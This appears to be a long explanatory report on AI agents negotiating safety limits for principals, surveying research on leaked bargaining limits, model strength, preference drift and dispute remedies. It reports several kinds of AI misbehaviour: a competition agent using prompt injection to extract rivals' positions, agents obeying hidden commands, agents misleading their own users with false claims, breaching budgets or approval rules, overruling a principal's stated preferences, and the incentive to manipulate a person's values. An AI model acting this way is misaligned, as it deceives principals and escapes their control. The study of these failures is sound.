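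Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured how much such a disclosure worsens the principal's deal in simulated negotiations over refunds, bills and private sales. The score is 0 for a deal exactly at the principal's limit and 1 for the best deal available. A simple rule-based agent that didn't reveal the limit averaged 0.70. The same agent averaged 0.00 when it added one sentence stating the limit. That is the worst case, because Liu programmed the other side to exploit every disclosure, and language models often fail to do so. But the 17 language models Liu tested revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model.

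A proxy can also weaken its principal's position without naming a number. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) describe an agent that is selling a used car for $15,000 and has been told to keep the owner's $12,000 minimum secret. When the buyer asks for her lowest price, the agent answers $12,000. The buyer then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $11,500 in cash, and the agent accepts, adding that the seller seems "pretty motivated". A rule against revealing the minimum would have prevented only the first mistake.

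Opening offers also affect the outcome. Suppose the operator's proxy opens at a limit of 10% (x = 0), and the hospital's opens at the 1% it considers fair (x = 0.5). If they split the difference, they agree on x = 0.25, or about 3.2%. If the hospital's proxy had opened at 0.1% (x = 1), splitting the difference would have given 1%. Pan and colleagues found that agents with more ambitious opening offers tended to earn more, with a typical correlation of 0.39.

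*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) found that a generous budget made buying agents less persistent. They tended to accept the first price within budget, and their average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller than with the tightest budgets. Some told the seller their budget, received an offer close to it and paid more than the list price. A hospital's proxy may likewise concede as much as the hospital allows, even when it doesn't need to.

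Training can reduce leaks. Most of the sampled replies from a small model trained for *Loyal Agents* (2026) revealed nothing confidential. The remaining leaks were mainly in bargaining, where price ceilings and deadlines come up. But a more guarded agent may be less useful. Li and Shi tried both special instructions and training, and each reduced leaks but also led to more legitimate requests being refused. When Liu gave their instructions to one model, the share of its negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%.

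A solver like the one in the Open Agency Architecture avoids these problems because it has no opening offers and nobody to pressure. But it needs every party's utility function and fallback, so the parties have to trust whoever runs it. If an operator bargaining with a hospital obtained that information about the hospital, it could work out which false report of its own preferences would get it the best deal. A hospital that doubts the solver's security might reasonably prefer its own negotiating agent, even if that agent sometimes gets a worse deal.

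### Do stronger models win better terms?

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes, and the agents then traded without further human input. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and the employees exchanged the goods traded in one of those runs. In two of the other runs, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5.

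For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern with older models haggling over electronics, vehicles and property. Buyers with weaker agents paid 1% to 2% more than in deals where DeepSeek-R1 acted for both sides, and sellers with weaker agents received 7% to 14% less.

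When models from different companies negotiate, the stronger one doesn't always win. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini reduced the buyer's share of the joint gains from 37.9% to 35.2%. But Alibaba's most capable Qwen model got only 27% of the gains when selling to top models from the other companies, while Google's most capable model got 48%. A hospital choosing a proxy by its general ability could therefore pick a poor negotiator.

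An agent's instructions can matter as much as its model. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini and held about 120,000 negotiations. Agents instructed to be warm reached more deals but got less from each one, while dominant agents got more from the deals they reached.

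The agent that took the most value for itself used prompt injection, planting commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions. Its author worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations, and a grid operator could hire such a person more easily than a patients' group could. The agent with the best overall results worked out its goals, price range and walk-away point before negotiating, and hid that analysis from the other side.

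In *Project Deal*, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for higher asking prices. This is probably because the competitors spent days testing and revising their instructions, whereas the employees only mentioned a preferred style in a short interview.

### Would the losing side notice?

In *Project Deal*, people represented by the weaker agent, Haiku, mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, with 4 as perfectly fair, and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which agent had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split at least as uneven as chance alone would often produce.

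The sums were small, and the participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so people might look more closely at a deal that mattered. But a blackout limit is harder to judge than the price of a bike, because the hospital's board can't look up what limits other hospitals accepted, and it could take decades of blackouts to tell a 1% limit from a 2% one.

Asking the proxy how the negotiation went isn't a reliable check either. Pan and colleagues found that agents misled or pressured their own users in 14.3% of the negotiations where a user was present. The rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. One agent urged its user to accept a price by claiming that the seller would go no lower, though the seller had never said so. This behaviour barely correlated with the user's payout, so a good deal isn't evidence that the proxy reported it honestly.

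### How often do agents break their limits?

How often agents exceed a budget or accept a losing contract depends heavily on the model. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, agents exceeded the buyer's budget in 0.4% of cases with GPT-4o-mini and 11.8% with the small Qwen2.5-7B. OpenAI's o3, one of the best negotiators they tested, still did so in 2.7%. Liang and Xu found that in 19.2% of negotiations, the weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the strongest never did.

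Liu's models agreed to terms worse than the principal's limit in 1% to 26% of negotiations. In 2% to 23%, they accepted a deal or shared a document without the required approval. Of all the agreements, 48% involved at least one of these breaches or a disclosure of confidential information. The models were open-weight, had at most 120 billion parameters, and mostly ran without extended reasoning, so the best models of late 2026 may do better.

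Numerical limits are fairly easy to enforce from outside the model. Liu tested an ordinary program that blocked unauthorised actions, and it prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements. But the program didn't read the agent's messages, so it didn't stop disclosures. It also couldn't have judged whether a clause in ordinary language, such as a promise to restore power "promptly", was acceptable to the principal.

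### What negotiators still lacked in 2017

In *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?* (2017), Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues asked why people so rarely used autonomous negotiators. They identified three requirements: knowledge of the user's preferences and of the subject, a long-term perspective, and the user's trust.

On the first, they wanted agents to ask the user questions during a negotiation, when the answers would be most useful, without wearing the user out. Language models have made this much easier, as the agents in Pan and colleagues' experiment show, but they can still miss obvious questions. One *Project Deal* agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

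Baarslag and colleagues also thought an agent might need two models of the subject, an accurate one for its own calculations and a simpler one for talking to the user. For a safety specification, the accurate one is the world model. Language models can help explain it to a hospital board, but somebody still has to check that the simpler version includes everything the board would care about.

Most of these experiments treat each negotiation as a single encounter, so the long-term requirement remains largely unmet. Real parties can trade over time. For example, the hospital might accept a 2% limit this year in return for a 0.5% limit once the operator has built a second power line. Its proxy would then have to remember the promise and notice if the hospital's needs changed.

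Users' trust in their agents has grown faster than their ability to judge whether it is deserved. Liang and Xu report that Walmart uses AI agents to negotiate with thousands of suppliers, and 46% of *Project Deal* participants said they would pay for such a service. Baarslag and colleagues wanted users' trust to be based on transparency about the possible results and risks, but the *Project Deal* participants were satisfied even though they couldn't tell when a weaker agent had cost them money.

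### How sensible choices can make everyone worse off

These requirements concern an agent and its own user. Madmon and Tennenholtz argue in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* that even if each party chooses the best agent for itself, the results can be bad for all of them.

In one of their examples, two parties are negotiating a contract, and each chooses between an expensive model and a cheap one. The second party can also add a tool that looks up market prices. Better models and the tool increase the total gains, but they cost money, and the tool shifts bargaining power to the party that has it. With the hospital as the first party and the operator as the second, these are their payoffs after costs, with the hospital's first:

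| | Hospital: expensive | Hospital: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Operator: expensive | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Operator: cheap | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Operator: expensive + tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Operator: cheap + tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The hospital does better with the cheap model whatever the operator chooses, and the operator does best with the cheap model and the tool whatever the hospital chooses. They therefore end up with 3.90 each. If both had paid for the expensive model and the operator had gone without the tool, they would have got 3.91 and 4.23. Neither can reach that outcome alone, because each would gain by switching back.

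As a remedy, Madmon and Tennenholtz propose a mediator that influences the parties' choice of agents before negotiation starts. For example, a platform could ban the tool. Both parties would then choose cheap models, and their total payoff would rise from 7.80 to 8.47. But the operator would get 3.85, slightly less than without the ban, so it would have a reason to object. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that mediation can take from one party to benefit another, and suggest that a mediator could be required to leave nobody worse off.

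They also applied the idea to existing data on 13 language models bargaining in pairs. If each side picked the best model for itself given the other's choice, both would use versions of Claude Sonnet, with a total payoff of about 0.073. Restricting both sides to Google's Gemini models raised the total by about 11%, but only if the platform also excluded Gemini 1.5 Flash. With that model available, both sides could settle on it and do worse than with no restriction.

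A more flexible mediator recommended a pair of models and gave the parties vouchers if both followed the advice. This raised the total by 29.6%, and the vouchers cost about 10% of the original total. Even if the whole cost counted as a loss, the gain would be almost 20%.

The 13 models are now old, so the specific recommendations are of little use. A mediator would also need to know in advance how each pair of models performs in that negotiation, and nobody has that data for safety specifications. Banning a tool has a further drawback if the tool is useful for something else, or if the parties find a way to use it secretly.

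### If both sides use the same model

Giving everyone the same base model would remove one source of unfairness, since no party could gain an advantage by paying for a better one. The parties still wouldn't be equal, as the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues shows. The model itself may also favour one side in the negotiation.

When Liang and Xu had copies of the same model negotiate with each other, buyers got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. If the hospital's share varied the same way, the blackout limit would be about 1.6%, 1% or 0.4%, depending on whose model the two sides agreed to use.

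Those percentages wouldn't transfer directly, because a hospital negotiating a safety limit is neither a buyer nor a seller. They also depended on how patient the prompts told each agent to be, which affected the division more than anything else in the experiment. But the range is wide enough that the parties should test a shared model for such a bias in negotiations like the one they plan to hold.

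Proxies that run on the same model also share its weaknesses. Liu's models followed commands hidden in the other side's messages in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained them. An attacker may need several different messages to fool the proxies of 1,000 households that use a variety of models, but if all the households use the same model, a message that fools one proxy will probably fool many others. Ordinary errors can also be correlated, as they were among Fell's household energy agents.

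Madmon and Tennenholtz's option of restricting everyone to one company's models would increase this risk and leave a single vendor serving parties with opposing interests.

### From prices to safety limits

The ways proxies concede when haggling over prices probably carry over to bargaining over safety specifications, because they arise in the conversation whatever its subject. A proxy that reveals its principal's minimum price could also reveal the laxest blackout limit the principal would accept. Differences in models and instructions will likely matter too, although nobody has measured how much they would change a safety limit.

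Measures of success carry over less well. Liang and Xu's agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time, which is good for a company that needs supplies. In the blackout bargain, no deal means the operator doesn't deploy the controller, and that may be the right result if the only limits on offer are unsafe. Speed also matters less. Liang and Xu assumed that delay reduces a contract's value, so their agents lost 21% to 34% of the possible gains by bargaining slowly. A specification that will govern a grid for years can usually wait another month, unless the controller would prevent serious blackouts in the meantime.

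The biggest difference is that people outside the negotiation bear much of the risk. Suppose the operator offers to buy the hospital new generators if it accepts a 5% limit instead of 1%. Both may benefit, and the deal would be excellent by the usual measure of joint gains. But 20,000 households on the same network could expect a long blackout every 20 years instead of every 100, and they would get nothing in return. More skilful negotiators might find such deals more often. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest including affected outsiders as parties in the model, so here someone would have to represent the households.

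Losses are also harder to spread out or undo. A shopper whose agent overpays by 2% can absorb the cost and use a different agent next time. The hospital has only one grid, and renegotiating will be expensive once the operator has trained a controller to follow a specification and laid off its human dispatchers.

That is a reason to look for problems before anyone signs. Anthropic could measure the effect of a weaker agent only because it ran the same market several times with different models. The hospital and the operator could likewise run their negotiation many times, then swap the two sides' models and run it again. If the limit stayed close to 1%, they could be more confident that it reflected their preferences. If it moved to 2% after the swap, they would know the choice of model was affecting it. Someone independent would have to keep the transcripts, since each run gives one side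 another chance to learn the other's limit.

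## How do a proxy and the person it represents drift apart?

Suppose the hospital's proxy passed every test on the day the hospital approved it. A year later, the parties are still bargaining over a draft specification with 40 clauses, and the proxy is still working from the same record. If the hospital's view of each clause has a 5% chance of changing within a year, and the changes are independent, the chance that the proxy is out of date on at least one clause is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. That chance passes 50% after about four months.

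In reality, one event can change several views at once. If the 40 clauses fall into ten groups of four that always change together, the chance of any outdated view after a year drops to about 40%. The expected number of outdated views is still two, so the hospital would have more years with none, but at least four in any year that had one. The 5% is only an illustration, because nobody seems to have measured how fast stakeholders change their minds about safety clauses.

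This growing divergence, called drift, has several sources. The hospital's views or circumstances may change. The modellers may revise the world model, so that old preferences refer to outdated terms. The developer may replace the language model behind the proxy. The proxy's questions may also change what people at the hospital think.

A developer can detect a revised world model or a new language model without asking the hospital. New circumstances often show up in the hospital's records, but a change of mind may not. The proxy's influence on the hospital is the hardest to detect, because it makes the hospital and the proxy agree.

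### Changing an answer without changing one's mind

The hospital may answer the same question differently on two occasions without having changed its view. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, in a different order each time. The analysis covers 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

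Participants departed from their usual choice at most 1% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but an average of about 10% to 18% of the time on controversial pairs. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

People took longer over the reversals than over their usual answers, so haste doesn't seem to explain them. Reversals were more common when a person's other answers implied that the two patients had similar priority. Someone who is almost indifferent can pick one patient on Monday and the other on Tuesday without changing their standards. This is a problem for anyone fitting a utility function, because close calls reveal the most about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

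A person can often reverse their choices even when their utility function is fixed. The resident chose the stricter draft in 73 of 100 comparisons, so any two of those answers would differ 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27), even though w, the weight the resident gives to strictness, never changed. A lasting change would be a shift in w. If the resident answered another 100 comparisons a year later and chose the stricter draft 60 times, the drop of 13 points would be about twice its standard error of 6.6 points, only just enough to suggest a real change.

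Boerstler and colleagues also looked for such shifts by training a separate model on each session's answers. In the larger study, models from two sessions with the same person on different days agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs. The figure would have been about 89% for simulated participants who followed one fixed rule throughout, so the real participants' standards probably changed between sessions. Models of two different people agreed on 73%, only about seven points lower than models of the same person.

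*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study of 404 people, with reversal rates of 6% to 20%. The study measured how steady each participant's repeated answers were and how well the models of their separate sessions agreed. It placed 147 people in the steadier half on both measures and 153 in the less steady half on both. Models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the less steady group. In that group, errors also tended to increase with the number of questions since training, so a record of someone's answers can begin to go out of date within days.

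Many participants in the steadier group came to rely on fewer features over time. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have got tired. A proxy should follow the first change and ignore the second, but both produce the same choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers must also ask people for their reasons.

The participants were lay people judging hypothetical patients, and a hospital board that discusses each answer may be more consistent. But developers would build a proxy from the same kind of paired comparisons, so they should expect some of the same noise.

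### When circumstances change

A hospital may need a new proxy even if its values haven't changed. The hospital with old generators had a utility of x³, which led to a blackout limit of about 0.3%. If it then buys new generators and its utility becomes x, the Nash solution rises to 1%. A proxy that isn't updated after the purchase would keep bargaining for 0.3%, and might give up something else the hospital wants in exchange.

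*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape et al., 2026) measured how often people's preferences change after life events. Over 13 weeks, 160 people described events they had planned and rated six preferences that each event might affect. They rated the same preferences again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, two to five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The estimate leaves out events that people cancelled or delayed, so it doesn't show how many ratings would have changed without the event.

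The same project tested whether language models notice such changes. It generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. One user had liked Socratic discussion but wanted direct advice after becoming a chief executive. She mentioned the job but didn't say that her preference had changed. The models then had to choose which of five replies best suited the user. One of the five fitted the old preference.

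The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Li and colleagues made the questions hard by keeping only those that five other models got wrong without the conversation history. When the models made mistakes on questions about changed preferences, they chose the outdated reply 29% of the time, only slightly more than the 25% expected by chance.

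In a follow-up on 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon received only the conversations that mattered, so they had little to search through, but they still scored 27% and 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. In a separate check of 60 cases, a majority of three annotators correctly inferred the new preference 87% of the time.

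Memory tools don't solve this, because a message about a new job looks nothing like a question about how to phrase advice. They can also lead a proxy to act on an outdated preference. In *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a test of how well models keep up with users, a system that retrieved stored facts about the user still relied on a short-term preference 51.4% of the time after it had expired.

A hospital's proxy may best handle drift by noticing events and asking about them. It could see the generator purchase in the hospital's records and ask whether the purchase affects the clauses on blackouts. A one-sentence reply would supply the kind of information that helped the models in *HorizonBench*. The drift detector in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) relies more on the user. It looks for phrases such as "changed my mind about", so it works only if the principal happens to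 tell the proxy about the change.

### When the models underneath change

Suppose the hospital accepted a 1% limit on the probability of a long blackout when the world model covered storms and equipment failures. If the modellers then add cyberattacks, the limit covers more causes of blackouts and is harder for the operator to meet. The meaning of the clause has changed, although neither side has changed its mind.

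The version control in the Open Agency Architecture would let software catch this drift. After carrying the old preferences over to the new world model, the software can check whether each party still ranks a set of test policies in the same order, and refer any reversal to the principal. That check would miss a change in the shape of a utility curve that leaves the order intact, so the developer should also repeat a few questions about gambles.

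Replacing a proxy's language model is riskier than it looks. A developer will probably load the hospital's old record into the new model and assume the proxy is the same. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with three open-weight models, giving each the same description of a rule-abiding office assistant and the same memories of resisting pressure. Across 5,760 runs, they asked the agents how they would handle such pressure, then put them in situations where someone pressed them to break a rule.

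All three models promised to comply, but their actual decisions differed significantly between some pairs of models and not others. The description and memories made one model much more compliant and had almost no effect on the other two. Asking a new proxy whether it still represents the hospital therefore doesn't test whether it does.

A better test is to run the old model twice on the same cases to measure how much its decisions vary anyway, then run the new model and check whether its decisions differ by more than that. The hospital doesn't have to take part. Following workplace rules is different from predicting a hospital's preferences, so Kang and colleagues' results don't show how large the drift would be, but their procedure would work for both tasks.

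The format of the record also matters when the model changes. Kang and colleagues cite an experiment by Goyal and Ray in which memories with a fixed structure transferred reliably to a new model, while compressed notes in ordinary language shifted accuracy by 9 to 13 points. A utility function in a solver should be even safer, since it no longer depends on the language model once the developer has fitted it.

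An agent's behaviour can drift even if nobody replaces its model. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of 23 models in long coding sessions, found that some moved substantially away from their usual assistant persona, and that compacting the conversation history didn't reliably restore it. Bargaining over 40 clauses could produce similarly long sessions, so a developer should test the proxy late in a negotiation as well as at the start.

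### A proxy can change its principal

The developers of the deliberation platform Habermolt saw how easily an interview can influence the view it is meant to record. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys give the example of a ban on social media for children under 15. A parent who has just answered a question about children's mental health will lean towards a ban, but the same parent will lean against it if the interviewer asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

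This is a problem for anyone who judges a proxy by its agreement with its principal. The developer could correct the proxy that used x^0.5 when the hospital's true utility was x. Or the proxy could ask the board so many questions about the dangers of gambling on a better deal that the board's own utility became x^0.5. In that case the agreed limit would still be 2.15%, but the board would now approve of it, and the proxy would score perfectly on any test that compared it with the current board.

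This can happen without anyone intending it. If a developer keeps the interview questions that lead to the most accurate predictions later, some of those questions may improve accuracy by making people more predictable.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the incentive formally. The usual model of an AI system's decisions scores every action with one fixed reward function. In this paper's model, the score also depends on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. The person can therefore give the same action a low score before the system influences them and a high score afterward.

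In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob at first scores seeing them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further viewing at +100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's scores at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because two later gains outweigh the initial loss. If only Bob's final opinion counts, converting him is worthwhile even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues think standard training on human feedback may resemble this second case, because people rate a model's answers after reading them.

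Sticking to Bob's original preferences isn't safe either. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it will keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Regular retraining may not help, because each time the developer asks, Bob will say he wants the same things. A proxy updated through yearly interviews could entrench a hospital's views in the same way.

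Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for such a system. Each one either could reward unwanted influence or was so cautious that the system might never be able to act. One of the cautious objectives allows the system to influence a person only if every version of that person would be at least as happy with the result as if the system had done nothing. This seems a reasonable standard for interview questions. The elicitor's question about nightly power cuts of three hours and fifty minutes would probably pass, because the hospital would hate those cuts by both its old and new standards. A question that changed the hospital's attitude to gambles would probably fail.

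To detect a proxy's influence on its principal, we would need to know how the principal's views would have developed without the proxy, which nobody can observe for a single hospital. With 10,000 households, a developer could assign different interview scripts at random and compare the average answers. A large gap would show that the scripts were affecting people's views, but not which households were affected or which script left people closer to the views they would have held without the proxy.

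### How Habermolt handles a change of mind

Habermolt lets users correct what their agents say for them at any time, so it offers some evidence of how correction works in practice. When Low and colleagues wrote their report in May 2026, Habermolt had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

An agent first chats with its user and saves what it learns in a plain text memory that it takes into every deliberation. On a schedule the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations, joins those where it judges that it knows enough to represent the user, and writes an opinion of two to four sentences. The user can also send it to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews them about the topic.

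Each agent can read everyone's opinions and propose a statement for the whole group. All the agents rank the proposed statements, and the platform picks a winner with the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements by how many agents prefer each one. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares the strongest chains of victories between them. When a new statement arrives, the platform places it in the middle of each agent's ranking until the agent next returns. Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and statements, and the platform then recalculates the winner.

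Agents wrote more similar opinions from memory than after an interview on the topic. The average similarity between opinions in the same deliberation was 0.745 from memory and 0.649 after an interview, on a scale where 1 means the texts have the same meaning. The interview figure comes from only 33 opinions. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Almost all of those agents had at least 200 characters of notes about their users, which is only two or three sentences. Agents with longer notes didn't write more distinctive opinions.

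Similarity is only indirect evidence of a problem, because users who agree should sound alike. Agents that ran outside the platform, presumably on a wider range of models, had almost the same similarity score, 0.747. Low and colleagues suspect that agents sometimes express the language model's view of a topic instead of the user's. If so, a new model could change the opinions that agents express for many users at once.

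The winning statements were also hard to act on. Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's method with nine others on ten deliberations, using two language models as judges. For each agent, the judges decided whether Habermolt's statement represented the user better than one that a single model had written from all the opinions. They favoured Habermolt's in 62% and 93% of clear verdicts, but gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being actionable, where 4 means that an official could draft a regulation from it. Statements by a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed about how representative those statements were: one preferred them to the same baseline in 26% of clear verdicts, and the other in 87%.

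A safety specification has to be actionable, since a verifier can't check a general sentiment. Vague statements can also hide drift. A hospital could change its mind several times and "adequately reliable" would still describe its view, but a limit of 1% would soon be wrong.

Only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion. When users did correct their agents, they often toned down a claim (for example, changing "essential" infrastructure to "supporting") or added a position the agent had left out. In three of 12 recorded exchanges, the user eventually gave up. In one of these, the user objected to an argument for world government by citing the failure of Soviet central planning. The agent accepted the point in its new draft but kept the conclusion. About half of the correction requests followed an email asking users to review risky opinions, so people would probably make fewer corrections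 unprompted.

When a user corrects their agent, Habermolt can't distinguish a fix to the agent's mistake from a change in the user's views. If the agent misunderstood a hospital from the start, all its earlier positions on the subject are suspect, but if the hospital changed its mind last week, those positions were right when the agent took them. Low and colleagues suggest asking users whether they are fixing a mistake or have changed their mind.

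The platform also doesn't update an agent's past opinions when the user corrects the agent's memory. The correction affects only what the agent writes from then on, so the user has to find and edit each opinion it has already given in other deliberations. The more the agent has contributed, the more work this takes. If a hospital's proxy had relied on the wrong running time for the generators in 12 clauses, the hospital would have to find and correct all 12.

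### What each remedy costs and misses

| Remedy | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled re-interviews | The principal's time | Changes between interviews |
| Abstaining without good grounds | Gaps in representation, or extra questions | Positions with good grounds in an outdated record |
| Alerts about likely misrepresentation | A short review each time | Positions that match an outdated record |
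| Expiry dates | Regular renewals | Changes before the expiry date |
| Memory that links views to positions | Recording and checking the links | Changes nobody reports and links nobody recorded |

With a yearly interview about all 40 clauses, the number of outdated views would rise from zero just after each interview to about two just before the next, averaging about one. Interviewing the hospital every three months would cut the average to about 0.25, but the hospital would have to give four times as many answers.

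Frequent interviews also pick up more noise. In three months, the hospital would change its mind on an average of only 0.5 clauses. If its answers departed from its usual view 10% of the time, the low end of what Boerstler and colleagues found on controversial choices, the interview would also pick up about four false changes. The developer should ask again about any clause whose answer has changed. If the errors are independent, a second question on another day would leave about 0.4 false changes, and a third about 0.04. This takes only a handful of extra questions, far fewer than another full interview.

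Sending the principal an occasional decision to check takes less time. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) suggests this for agents that decide which personal data to share. Checking two random clauses a month would take the hospital very little time, but getting through all 40 would take 20 months. It makes more sense to check the most important clauses more often.

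Expiry dates can follow the same principle. At a 5% yearly rate of change, a view is 95% likely to still be current after a year. If the hospital wants 99% confidence about its ventilator clause, that view should expire after about ten weeks. The dates should stay secret, because an operator who knew them could stall until the hospital's objection lapsed.

A proxy has to recognise that it is guessing before it can abstain. Habermolt's instructions tell agents to say they have no clear position when the user's profile gives no clear signal, but the 36 identical openings suggest that this doesn't always work. Low and Duys propose that any claim about what a group believes should rest on the participants' actual words. A developer could apply the same rule to a single proxy by requiring it to quote the part of the hospital's record that supports each position, or abstain if it can't. The proxy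 would still defend an outdated view confidently, because the old quotation would still be in the record.

Alerts have a similar limitation. Each week, Habermolt emails users about one of their agent's recent actions, which a language model chooses by comparing what the agent did with the agent's memory of the user. This comparison can reveal when the agent departs from the memory, but not when the memory no longer matches the user. Alerts also don't help if users ignore them, and Low and Duys found that getting people to come back was at least as hard as representing them.

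Finding the stranded contributions requires a record of which positions depend on which views. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, built such a record into a memory for AI agents, based on a 1970s idea called truth maintenance. The program stores each fact with links to the conclusions and decisions that rely on it. When new evidence replaces a fact, the program follows those links and marks everything that relied on the fact for review or as history, without deleting anything.

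The hospital proxy's memory might contain the fact that the generators last six hours, the conclusion that longer blackouts are dangerous, and the proxy's position on clause 12. When the hospital buys new generators, the program marks the six-hour figure as superseded, the conclusion as needing verification, and the position as a historical record. It leaves a note about the generators' noise unchanged, although a search for similar text might have flagged it.

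Wang and colleagues tested the system with 300 questions. When they switched off the step that follows the links, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11, though a difference that size could be due to chance. They also supplied the links, whereas a proxy would have to work them out from months of interviews and negotiations. The system can't flag a position if nobody recorded what that position depended on.

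In a bargain, the links would also have to cover concessions. Suppose the proxy accepted a laxer limit on short power cuts in return for a stricter one on long blackouts, on the assumption that the hospital's generators would last only six hours. If the hospital gets new generators, it may want to reverse that trade, which would mean reopening both clauses, including the laxer limit that the operator thought was settled.

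## Who decides when a person and their proxy disagree?

Suppose the hospital's proxy has accepted x = 1/3, a blackout limit of about 2.15%. The hospital's board expected 1% and objects. The operator replies that the hospital sent a proxy to make a deal, and the proxy made one.

Whether the hospital should be able to get out of the deal depends on why it objects.

### Four reasons to object

The proxy may have used the wrong utility function for the hospital because the developer fitted the curve badly. In this case, the hospital's answers to questions about gambles implied a utility of x, but the proxy bargained with x^0.5. The remedy is to correct the curve and run the bargain again, which gives 1%. The operator loses only what it gained from the error, unless it has already spent money because of the deal.

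The hospital may have changed its mind since the developer built the proxy. Its utility was x^0.5 then, but it is now x because a long blackout at another hospital alarmed the board. If the board reported this before it saw the deal, the parties can run the bargain again with the new curve. If it reported the change only afterwards, the operator can't tell a real change of mind from a bargaining tactic, so the hospital should have to pay to reopen the deal or wait for the next negotiation.

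The hospital may just dislike the compromise. Its utility is still x^0.5, and its mandate, the authority it gave the proxy, covered any limit from x = 0.3 upwards. In that case, the deal should stand even though the hospital would have preferred a stricter limit, because nearly everyone who compromises would have preferred something else.

Or the proxy may have overruled the hospital. The board's answers gave a utility of x, but the developer designed the proxy to serve the hospital's considered interests rather than its stated ones. The proxy inferred from the hospital's insurance policies that the board would be more cautious about gambles if it thought harder, so it used x^0.5. I think this is a misuse of the mandate, although there is a serious argument for it.

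The board may say the same thing in all four cases, so somebody has to look at the evidence. It helps to ask which guaranteed limit the hospital finds as good as a coin toss between limits of 10% and 0.1%. The answer is 1% if the hospital's utility is x, and about 3.2% if it is x^0.5.

| What happened | Answer before the bargain | Answer now | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy misread the hospital | 1% | 1% | Correct the curve and bargain again |
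| The hospital changed its mind | 3.2% | 1% | Reopen the deal, at the hospital's expense if it reported the change late |
| The hospital dislikes the compromise | 3.2% | 3.2% | The deal stands |
| The proxy overruled the hospital | 1% | 1% | Restore the hospital's own curve and bargain again |

The old answers are the best evidence because the hospital gave them before it knew how the bargain would turn out. A board that regrets the deal could now say 1% regardless of its real view, but the records would then show a change of mind rather than a mistake by the proxy. Whoever checks should ask several questions on different days, since people often reverse close choices without changing their views. They would also need the proxy's log, which should show whether the proxy misread the hospital's answers or deliberately set them aside.

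### Rules for getting out of a deal

A good rule has to keep the proxy's errors from binding the hospital while still letting the operator rely on what the proxy agreed to, and these demands are in tension.

| Rule | Does it protect the hospital from errors? | Can the operator rely on the deal? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before commitment | Only from errors the board notices | Yes, once the board has signed |
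| Ratification afterwards | Only from errors the board notices | Not until the board ratifies |
| Unrestricted veto | Yes, if the board notices in time | No |
| Limited authority | Only from errors that would cross the limits | Yes, if it can check the limits |
| Independent arbiter | From errors that the records reveal | Yes, once the time for objections has passed |

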